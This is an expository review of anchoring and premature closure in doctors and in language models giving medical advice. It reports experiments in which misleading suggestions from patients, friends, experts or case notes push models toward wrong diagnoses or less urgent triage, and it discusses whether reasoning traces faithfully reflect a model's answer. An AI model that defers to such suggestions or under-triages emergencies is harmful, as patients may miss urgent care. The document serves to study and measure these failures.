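# Anchoring and premature closure in AI reasoning for clinical and counselling support

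## Anchoring, premature closure and reasoning traces

Anchoring and premature closure are errors of judgement that researchers have studied mainly in doctors. A clinician who anchors gives early information, or a first hypothesis, more weight than later evidence warrants. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis, plan or advice before gathering enough information to support it. Both appear regularly in accounts of missed and late diagnoses, and many experiments on them use vignettes (short written patient cases).

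Language models now answer medical questions for clinicians and patients, and some people turn to them for counselling. Many write out their reasoning before they answer. This raises the question of whether the models are prone to anchoring and premature closure, as clinicians are, and whether a reader could tell from the reasoning. The answer alone doesn't show whether either error occurred, because a doctor can weigh every finding correctly and still miss a rare disease, or can anchor on a first guess that happens to be right.

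### Four errors in one patient

A hypothetical 70-year-old man with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Before a doctor sees him, the triage nurse types "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). Heart failure could well explain the symptom, because it can make fluid back up into the lungs. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, could also explain it, but can kill and needs different treatment. Both belong on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Later, the man's left calf turns out to be swollen and tender, which suggests a clot in a deep vein of the leg, the usual source of clots in the lung.

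A doctor has anchored on the note if she examines the calf and thinks of embolism, but raises her estimate of it far too little. Premature closure is when she sends the man home with a higher dose of his heart medicine and never looks at his legs. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that fits the current hypothesis and neglecting evidence against it. She shows it if she orders only the tests that could support heart failure and puts the calf down to fluid retention. Search satisficing is when she stops looking once she has found one plausible explanation. For example, the chest X-ray shows fluid and the man does have worsening heart failure, so she doesn't look for the clot he also has.

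The literature does not distinguish these terms very well. *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on diagnostic error from the University of California, San Francisco, lists anchoring and premature closure in a single row of its table of biases. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* lists search satisficing as a subtype of premature closure. Part of the confusion comes from one error leading to another. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study of simulated emergencies, doctors who anchored took longer to reach the correct diagnosis and were more prone to premature closure.

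Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate the two errors by when they occur. Anchoring distorts the weight a person gives to the first cue, which might be something with no medical meaning, such as a patient's number in the queue. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, which then influences what the doctor asks, orders and believes. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from the final diagnosis, so Martínez and Martínez recommend recording which tests and facts a doctor requests, and asking for a diagnosis both before and after the misleading cue.

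They also argue that the errors need different remedies. Anchoring may respond to a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule or prompt that makes the decision-maker stop and consider alternatives before committing. Confirmation bias needs more laborious remedies, such as searching for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a debiasing prompt, an instruction that warns the model about a bias or tells it to counteract it.

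### A triage note that mentions heart failure

Real records contain triage notes like the invented man's. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits by patients with diagnosed heart failure who came in short of breath. The visits were to 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics between 2011 and 2018. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and in 4.1% of visits that entry mentioned heart failure. The diagnosis was already in every patient's record, so mentioning it appeared to add no new information.

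After adjustment for the patients' other characteristics, doctors still tested for embolism less often when the note mentioned heart failure (8.8% of visits against 13.4%). When they did test, they started 15.5 minutes later (90.4 minutes after arrival against 74.9). Doctors also ordered the blood test that helps to detect worsening heart failure more often when the note mentioned heart failure (78.0% against 71.1%). In the emergency department, they diagnosed embolism in 0.08% of visits with heart failure in the note and 0.23% of the others. Over the following 30 days, however, the total shares diagnosed were similar, at 1.2% and 1.1%.

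The argument for anchoring rests on that last pair of figures. If the note had picked out patients at lower risk, less testing would have been appropriate. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, which is compatible with a somewhat lower risk but not with one low enough to match the drop in testing of about a third. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label was associated with delayed diagnosis.

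Some of this evidence is thin. Only about 4,400 visits had the label, and the unadjusted rate of embolism diagnosed on the spot in those visits was 0.05%, or roughly two patients. The rate in the other visits would have predicted ten or eleven. The study is also observational, and patients with the label had longer histories of heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for those differences, compared visits to the same doctor, and found much the same in a smaller matched sample. But the records lacked some things a doctor sees, such as swelling in both legs. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" probably says the same to the doctor, who may respond to the patient and never read the note. The extra heart failure tests would fit confirmation bias as well as anchoring. Ly and colleagues suggest that giving doctors the patient's symptoms without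 the diagnosis might reduce the effect.

### A distracting finding, early or late

Hospital records cannot show what the same doctor would have done if the facts had come in a different order. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) varied the order experimentally. They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 vignettes based on real patients. Each vignette had three versions: without a distracting finding, with one at the start, and with one at the end. Each student diagnosed all 12 cases once, four in each version.

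In one vignette, a heavy drinker has upper abdominal pain, a liver with an irregular surface and spider-like blood vessels on his chest. These findings point to cirrhosis. The vignette also includes a distraction, an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and a student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had been misled by it. History, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one.

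| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Errors that match the distraction | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| Late | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |
| Early | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |

Accuracy here is an average score, with half marks for partly correct answers. Students who encountered the distraction early read about 11% faster than students who encountered none, and about 16% faster on the physical examination screen. Al Essa and colleagues regard this as the first direct measurement of premature closure, with students putting less effort into the rest of the case because they already had an answer. A rival theory holds that the distraction makes two diagnoses compete in the student's mind, which would slow reading, but they found no sign of slower reading.

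The order effect is weaker than it looks in the table. Accuracy was 11% in the early group and 17% in the late group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The early group read significantly faster than students with no distraction and the late group did not, but this doesn't show that the early and late groups differed from each other. The instructions told students to work as quickly as possible and added that first impressions are often correct, which comes close to encouraging premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the faster reading could come from confirmation bias, if students skimmed the later screens for supporting evidence.

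Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary in the same journal, questions whether the students were biased at all. He points out that, to the student, the distracting finding is one more fact about the patient, and it does make the other disease more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires a shift towards that disease. A computer applying the rule to these cases would shift too, and Norman reports that an AI model of the calculation for the cirrhosis case supported this. He complains more broadly that the literature keeps adding biases, that reviewers cannot agree on which one a given case shows, and that teaching people about biases has done little to reduce errors.

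Norman is right about the comparison between cases with and without the distraction, because an old prostate cancer should make a student think recurrence somewhat more likely. Nobody has published the correct probabilities for the twelve cases, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 27% was sound updating and how much was error. His argument does, however, provide a test for error based on when the finding appears. He accepts that a Bayesian system would reach the same probability whether the finding came early or late, and he sets aside the students' early–late difference as small. By his own reasoning, a larger and better measured difference would suggest that the students had reasoned wrongly.

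Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a consequence of a clinician's confidence in an early, misleading hypothesis, rather than as a bias. They think missing knowledge makes clinicians susceptible to it. In their earlier experiments, bias had no effect on doctors who knew which findings separate look-alike diseases. That would help explain why preclinical students, who scored only 27% on the undisturbed cases, were so easy to mislead.

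The point about confidence has some support from a study of practising doctors. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, gave 194 family doctors in England two cases, one of chest pain and one of breathlessness. The doctors named a first diagnosis, rated their certainty from 0 to 10, and then received further, ambiguous information. They changed the diagnosis about half the time. For each extra point of initial certainty, the odds of a change were about a fifth lower. Across the paper's three experiments, the more confident doctors also gathered less information. However, certainty was not randomly assigned, and doctors with good grounds for their first diagnosis would also be more certain of it and less likely to change it.

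### The same evidence in two orders

Separating error from sound updating requires a case where the right answer is known. The numbers below for the breathless man are invented.

Suppose that, before anyone reads the note or looks at his legs, the odds of embolism are 1:4. Of every five such patients one has a clot, a probability of 20%. A likelihood ratio measures what a finding is worth: how many times more common it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Let the triage note have a ratio of 1/2, so that it counts mildly against embolism, and the swollen calf a ratio of 8. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a multiplication:

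odds after the evidence = prior odds × ratio of the note × ratio of the calf

1/4 × 1/2 × 8 = 1

Odds of 1:1 are a probability of 50%. With the calf first the odds rise to 2:1 and the note then halves them to 1:1, so the order makes no difference. (The sum assumes that, among patients with a clot and among patients without one, the note and the calf are unrelated. If they are related, the second ratio has to allow for the first, and the total still comes out the same either way.)

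Anchoring occurs when the doctor gives the later evidence less than its full weight. One way to represent this is to replace the later ratio with its square root. The calf finding then counts for about 2.8 instead of 8, and the odds come to 1/4 × 1/2 × 2.8, or about 0.35, which is a probability of 26%. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring this way, as a final estimate that stays too close to its starting value.

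| What the doctor does | Final probability of embolism |
|---|---|
| Weighs both findings fully, in either order | 50% |
| Note first, then underweights the calf | 26% |
| Calf first, then underweights the note | 59% |
| Reads the note and stops | 11% |

In the second row, the doctor noticed the swollen calf and moved her estimate of the probability of embolism in the right direction, from 11% to 26%. Her notes would mention the calf and record that embolism had become more likely. Someone reading them would find nothing obviously wrong unless they knew how much a swollen calf should raise that probability.

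The second and third rows contain the same facts in a different order but give answers of 26% and 59%, so at least one must be wrong, whatever the true ratios are. A tester can therefore detect error from an order effect without knowing the correct probability. In ordinary conversation, however, order can carry information, since people often begin with what worries them most, so a fair test has to make the order plainly arbitrary. The test also misses errors that don't depend on order, such as a doctor always underrating swollen calves, whether they are mentioned early or late.

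The objection about updating is weaker against the triage-note study than against the vignettes. In this example, the note deserves some weight because its likelihood ratio is set at 1/2. In the veterans' records, the risk of embolism was about the same with and without the label, so the real ratio was near 1 and a Bayesian doctor would hardly have changed their estimate of that risk.

### When stopping is an error

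The 11% in the last row of the table is correct given the note alone. Whether the doctor was wrong to stop there depends on what further tests would cost and what they could prevent.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer quantified this trade-off by deriving two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the test would do more harm than good. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

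*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) cites a calculation by this method that puts the testing threshold for embolism at only 1.8%. Below that, even a D-dimer, a simple blood test, does more harm than good, because a positive result leads to a scan with radiation and injected dye, and sometimes to unnecessary blood thinners. The breathless man's 11% is about six times the threshold, so stopping there is premature closure. Stopping at 11% would not be a mistake for a disease with a testing threshold of 15%.

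The *2026 Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology (Creager, 2026) supports a D-dimer test first when the probability is below 50%, and recommends an immediate scan when it is above. The man would get the blood test at 26% and go straight to a scan at 59%, so the order in which the doctor learned two facts would have changed his care. The guideline also gives a figure of 2%, which is the accepted failure rate of a diagnostic strategy (the share of patients who turn out to have a clot after a completed work-up has ruled one out), not a threshold for testing.

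Stopping early can be appropriate. Freund and colleagues describe an eight-item bedside checklist for patients whom a doctor already considers unlikely to have an embolism. In the original study, 1.4% of patients who passed all eight items had an embolism, just under the threshold, though the confidence interval reached 3%. Such patients can go without even the blood test. The man would fail the checklist because of his age and his leg. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, quote a motto for premature closure, "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops", but they argue that shortcuts often serve patients well. An electrocardiogram with the characteristic pattern of a heart attack justifies admitting the patient to the coronary unit before anyone works through the alternatives.

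In the triage-note study, only 1.1% of patients had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days. This is below the 1.8% threshold, so doctors may have been right to leave many of them untested. The records don't show which patients had a risk above the threshold. The study is therefore evidence that doctors gave a label too much weight, but much weaker evidence that they stopped too soon.

An AI assistant cannot examine a patient's calf, but it can ask the patient about it. If it cannot get the missing fact, it can abstain or escalate. Abstaining means declining to answer because the information does not support an answer. Escalating means passing the case to a clinician or to urgent care. An assistant that advises the breathless man to take an extra water tablet when the probability of a clot is 11% has reached a conclusion as prematurely as the doctor who sends him home.

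### Reasoning traces

Both signs of error are easier to look for in a language model than in a person, whether the sign is an effect of order or a stop above the testing threshold. Students remember a case they have diagnosed, so Al Essa and colleagues showed each student only one version of it. A model in a fresh conversation, with any memory feature switched off, has no record of the previous run. A tester can therefore present the case of the breathless man hundreds of times with the note first and hundreds of times with the calf first, then compare the answers.

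A tester can also read a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text in which the model works through a problem before or alongside its answer. Language models generate text one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has written. If the trace for the breathless man opens with "this is most likely heart failure", that sentence becomes part of the input for every later step, so an early hypothesis can influence the conclusion. The model can also use the trace to write down the calf finding, compare it with the hypothesis and revise the hypothesis.

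Reasoning traces can come from prompting or from training. With an ordinary model, the user can ask for a trace by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" or by supplying examples of worked solutions. The resulting trace, called a prompted chain of thought, is usually short and resembles the explanations in the text the model learned from. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers, without the user asking for one. The developer typically has the model attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforces whatever writing led to correct answers. These traces can run to thousands of words and include false starts, checks and reversals. A result obtained with one kind of trace may not hold for the other, since an ordinary model may write three sentences defending its first idea where a reasoning model goes through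 the differential diagnosis twice.

Martínez and Martínez recommend thinking aloud as one way to tell anchoring from confirmation bias in clinicians, though they warn that such reports need careful analysis. Either kind of reasoning trace may resemble a doctor thinking aloud, but it also raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. A model might list the swollen calf and discuss it sensibly when the triage note had already determined its answer. A clinician who takes the sensible discussion as proof of a sound answer is open to automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

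Users often do not see the trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed a summary written by a model. Google and Anthropic later introduced summaries too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in 2025 with a full trace that anyone can read. Errors in reasoning are harder to find from a summary. If the summary of the breathless man's case leaves out the calf, the model may never have considered it, or the summariser may have dropped it, and a clinician with only the summary cannot tell which.

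## Misleading suggestions from patients, relatives and case notes

A tester who cannot see a model's reasoning trace can still compare its answers. In the standard experiment, the tester gives the model the same case twice, once as written and once with a misleading suggestion added, such as a patient's theory or a friend's reassurance. The medical facts stay the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the suggestion.

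*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, the starting point for much of this work. It is a set of 1,273 vignettes built from questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The test adds to each question a prompt that imitates one of seven cognitive biases, all of which had made doctors less accurate in experiments. For the breathless man, such a prompt might add that he is sure it's his heart again. The prompts reduced accuracy by 10% to 26%, depending on the model. The paper describes its prompts as somewhat simplistic and predicts that subtler ones would reduce accuracy more.

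A fall in accuracy does not prove faulty reasoning because, as Norman argued about the distracted students, a suggestion can be evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much a patient's own theory should count. If the facts of a case make the correct diagnosis 90% likely and the patient's preferred diagnosis 5% likely, the odds are 18:1. To reverse them, the patient's belief would have to be more than 18 times as common among people who have the suggested disease as among people who have the correct one. Few self-diagnoses are that informative. But a model with less medical knowledge might put the two diagnoses at 45% and 35%, and a ratio of 1.3 would then be enough to reverse their order.

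A model with weak knowledge can therefore be reasonable in changing its answer after a suggestion and still lose marks, especially if every suggestion in the experiment is wrong. The meaning of each result depends on how much real information the suggestion carried.

### A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) replaced the added sentence with a whole conversation. They also used 1,273 licensing-examination cases, with GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, playing the patient. In a standard consultation, the simulated patient gave a full and balanced account. In a biased one, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four options without explaining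 its choice.

| Model | Accuracy, standard patient | Accuracy, insistent patient | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

Besides the loss of accuracy, Zuo and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that matched the patient's belief. This share is better evidence of anchoring than the loss of accuracy. A long, lopsided conversation could lower accuracy just by confusing the model, but the errors would then spread over all three wrong options, at about 33.3% each. If the model has anchored on the patient's theory, its errors should concentrate on that option. Across the six models, the matching share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0%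 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The 33.3% baseline is probably too low. GPT-4o-Mini chose the patient's belief by scoring the wrong options for plausibility, and a model that errs is more likely to pick a plausible option even when nobody argues for it. Zuo and colleagues do not report how often errors in standard consultations fell on that same option, but their other figures set limits on it. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of biased consultations (81% of the 75% it got wrong), but it was wrong in only 36% of standard ones. Even if all of those errors had been the same plausible option, the insistent patient would still have added at least 24 percentage points.

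The same calculation is inconclusive for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model gave the patient's answer in 16% of biased consultations and made errors of some kind in 27% of standard ones. If three in five of those standard errors were already the most plausible wrong option, the patient's insistence did not make that answer more common.

A real patient's belief carries some information, which could justify some deference by ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, but a model that is right 64% of the time should not adopt the patient's answer in 61% of cases unless insistent patients are usually right. The losses were largest in the models with the least medical knowledge, which fits both the calculation above and Al Essa and colleagues' view that missing knowledge makes clinicians easy to mislead.

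The patient in this experiment stated a belief and also played down the facts that contradicted it, though the account still mentioned them. The models saw only this account, never the original case, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a worse history rather than from the stated belief. Zuo and colleagues describe their patient's bias as strong and unusually constant, and say the test may overestimate the effect in ordinary consultations.

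### A friend who says it's nothing serious

Suggestions from third parties are usually milder. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch in January 2026, when it ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results and examination findings. The researchers ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

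In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels beforehand. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels acceptable.

In the borderline vignettes, the recommendation changed in 3.3% of responses without a remark (8 of 240) and 13.3% of responses with one (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for recommendations changing more easily in some vignettes than in others. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

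The paper's abstract attributes the effect to friends and family who minimised the symptoms, but some of the remarks raised a false alarm instead, and the counts combine the two kinds. Of all 40 changes, with or without a remark, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

Remarks had no significant effect in the clear-cut vignettes. Among clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the rate of under-triage (advice less urgent than the case requires) was 17.9% without a remark and 13.4% with one, according to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

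This is roughly how a sound reasoner would treat weak evidence. A friend who has seen the patient may have noticed something, and a small piece of information can change a close decision without affecting an obvious one. The odds ratio is good evidence that ChatGPT Health responds to such remarks, but not that it gives them too much weight.

In a replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling result with a different model. They ran the symptoms-only form of two of the emergency vignettes on two models, using all 16 conditions of each vignette. One vignette described an asthma attack and the other diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

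| Model | Emergency | Sent to emergency department, no remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The patient with ketoacidosis is a young man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and nauseated. A friend's opinion gives no information about the acid in his blood, so a drop from eight to one is hard to explain as sound updating. However, this result comes from only one vignette, with eight responses in each condition. Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.2 ran with it, so the difference in their results may not be due to the models themselves.

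### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

Press coverage of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues focused on another finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses, it told patients who needed the emergency department to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Misleading remarks do not explain this. Across all the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, 20 of the 35 under-triaged responses were given to patients who had passed on no remark.

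ChatGPT Health often identified the danger when explaining its advice. In one asthma response, it called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised waiting. In several ketoacidosis responses, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which is an emergency even when mild, but still recommended an appointment within two days. Similarly, the doctor in the earlier example recorded the swollen calf but gave it too little weight. If ChatGPT Health was anchoring, it anchored on a reassuring finding in the case itself, such as normal speech, rather than on anything a friend had said.

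The 52% comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. A referee objected in the paper's published reviews that the figure of 960 responses overstates the amount of testing, because most of the variations had little effect on the answer.

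In DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but objected to its format, arguing that the company built the tool for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions. The test prompt did rule out such a conversation by telling ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

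Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were clear and complete, and that real patients would give the tool less information. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, which *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses alongside theirs, offers some support for this. In that study, language models gave accurate triage advice when they received the full scenario, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public described it to them.

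Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the objection about format by running the 60 vignettes, without remarks, on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the clinical facts fixed and varied the wording and the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
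|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |

The 50% figure, which appears to confirm the original result, comes largely from the scoring. In every one of those "missed" emergencies, the answer advised seeing a doctor the same day, and often going to the emergency department if a home test came back high. Two language models acting as judges had to give each answer a single letter, and they marked this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers rated most of them safe, and did not agree that the asthma case could only be an emergency, as the benchmark classified it.

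Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that ChatGPT Health's 52% is a poor estimate of how often people with real emergencies would get bad advice. They have not shown that the figure was an artefact, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region and they could not test it. Their criticism weakens the finding about friends' remarks less, because the format was the same with and without the remarks.

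OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company says its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs comparably to its frontier models on its own health evaluations. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Those questions contained no misleading suggestions, so the results don't show whether the newer models resist them better.

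### Expert opinions, hints and invented terms

An expert's opinion should carry more information than a friend's. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They gave ten models, five of them reasoning models, 400 questions in the style of the radiology board examination. All the questions had four options, and half included an image. The researchers asked each question once on its own and once with each of three additions.

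| Added to the question | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

All three additions pushed accuracy on the image questions below 25%, the score expected from guessing. Confusion alone would not push it that low, so the additions must have steered the models towards particular wrong answers. This below-chance accuracy is the same kind of evidence as the matching share in the simulated consultations.

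The expert-like statement did the most harm, but the models also had the best reason to follow it. Radiologists who sound sure of a diagnosis are usually right, so a model should give their answer some weight, and more if it reads the image poorly. The hint about sophistication contains no information about the patient, yet it lowered scores by 10 points on the text questions and 44 on the image questions. The models may have treated it as an instruction, which is a different fault from anchoring. The misleading fact is closest to what clinicians mean by an anchor, and it lowered scores on the text questions by only 4.4 points.

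Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put made-up medical terms into questions for chatbots. The chatbots routinely elaborated on the invented detail and confidently explained conditions that do not exist, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. They accepted a false premise rather than failing to weigh later evidence, but the finding suggests that a wrong entry in a patient's notes could pass into a model's answer unchallenged.

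The cleanest comparisons change only the wording or order of a case. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes one such study, published by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in *NEJM AI*. They wrote ten vignettes, each in two versions with identical clinical facts, and asked GPT-4 to answer as 500 different clinicians. GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten vignettes.

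One of the vignettes is close to the breathless man's case. GPT-4 included pulmonary embolism among the possible diagnoses every time when the vignette opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. Embolism belongs on the differential diagnosis whichever detail comes first, so omitting it was an error.

Wang and Redelmeier also compared GPT-4 with doctors. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the vignette gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates, a gap of 63 percentage points. The gap among physicians in earlier research was 34 points. In another vignette, GPT-4 interpreted a screening test better than doctors usually do, because it took proper account of how common the disease was.

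The comparison is loose, because the physicians' figures come from older experiments with similar cases, and 500 personas of one model are not 500 independent opinions. Both models in the study are also several generations old. The other model, Gemini-1.0-Pro, showed no such effect in the surgery vignette, and some of its biases were the opposite of doctors' biases. For example, it was less likely to order a test when the patient pressed for one.

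## Whether longer reasoning resists a misleading suggestion

Many of the models that followed the misleading suggestion in these experiments had little chance to reason first. Zuo and colleagues, for instance, had their models choose an option without explaining it. A longer reasoning trace might have made a model more likely to consider a finding that contradicts the suggestion, such as the breathless man's swollen calf. But it could also have led the model to explain that finding away and argue more persuasively for the wrong answer.

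Single cases illustrate both possibilities. In a simulated consultation in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), an AI doctor is told that a confused, feverish and stiff patient may have viral encephalitis. It first agrees that this is an important possibility, but after weighing the patient's long-term use of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, it settles on neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to such drugs. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family receives new data about a patient in three rounds, but it diagnoses an infection throughout and never identifies the relapse of the patient's blood disorder.

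To find out which is more common, a tester has to run the same model on the same cases with more and less reasoning, and with and without the suggestion. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough, because reasoning could make a model more accurate in general and leave it just as easy to mislead.

### A colleague's notes on 61 hospital cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, made this comparison with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut off before the doctors' discussion began. They tested eight models at 21 settings, since several of the models let the user choose how much they reason. Each model had to list three to seven possible diagnoses and recommend next steps, under three conditions:

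- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert colleague's notes, with a list of diagnoses that included the correct one and appropriate next steps.
- It received misleading notes instead. These had the same list with the correct diagnosis deleted, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the colleague. Each model ran 20 times per case in each condition. The misleading notes reduced the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the reduction was statistically significant at 14 of the 21 settings.

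| Model | Reasoning | Points lost to misleading notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B | None | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 80B | Thinking version | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | None | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | Higher settings | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Various budgets | 1.6 to 4.9, no trend |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | None (a gain of 0.2) |

The results for GPT-5 and Qwen3 support the idea that longer reasoning protects against a misleading suggestion. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't support it, but they aren't strong evidence against it. Sonnet lost only 3.2 points even without extended reasoning, so longer reasoning had little room to help, and Lopez and colleagues did not run Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning off.

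Reasoning may have protected GPT-5 by improving its diagnoses, without making it any more critical of the notes. Working alone, the model included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its lists without reasoning and 82.5% with more reasoning. As with the insistent patients, better knowledge alone would make a model harder to mislead.

The notes were also a mild form of misleading. The colleague never argued against the correct diagnosis and only left it out.

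### What the models copied

With the expert's notes, models included the correct diagnosis more often at all 21 settings, by 20.4 points on average. Better reasoning probably explains some of the gain, since a good list can prompt a model to consider a disease it had missed. But the correct diagnosis was on the list, so a model that simply copied the list would have scored almost perfectly. The models did copy something, because the share of runs in which the model's diagnoses matched at least three of the colleague's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the same share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

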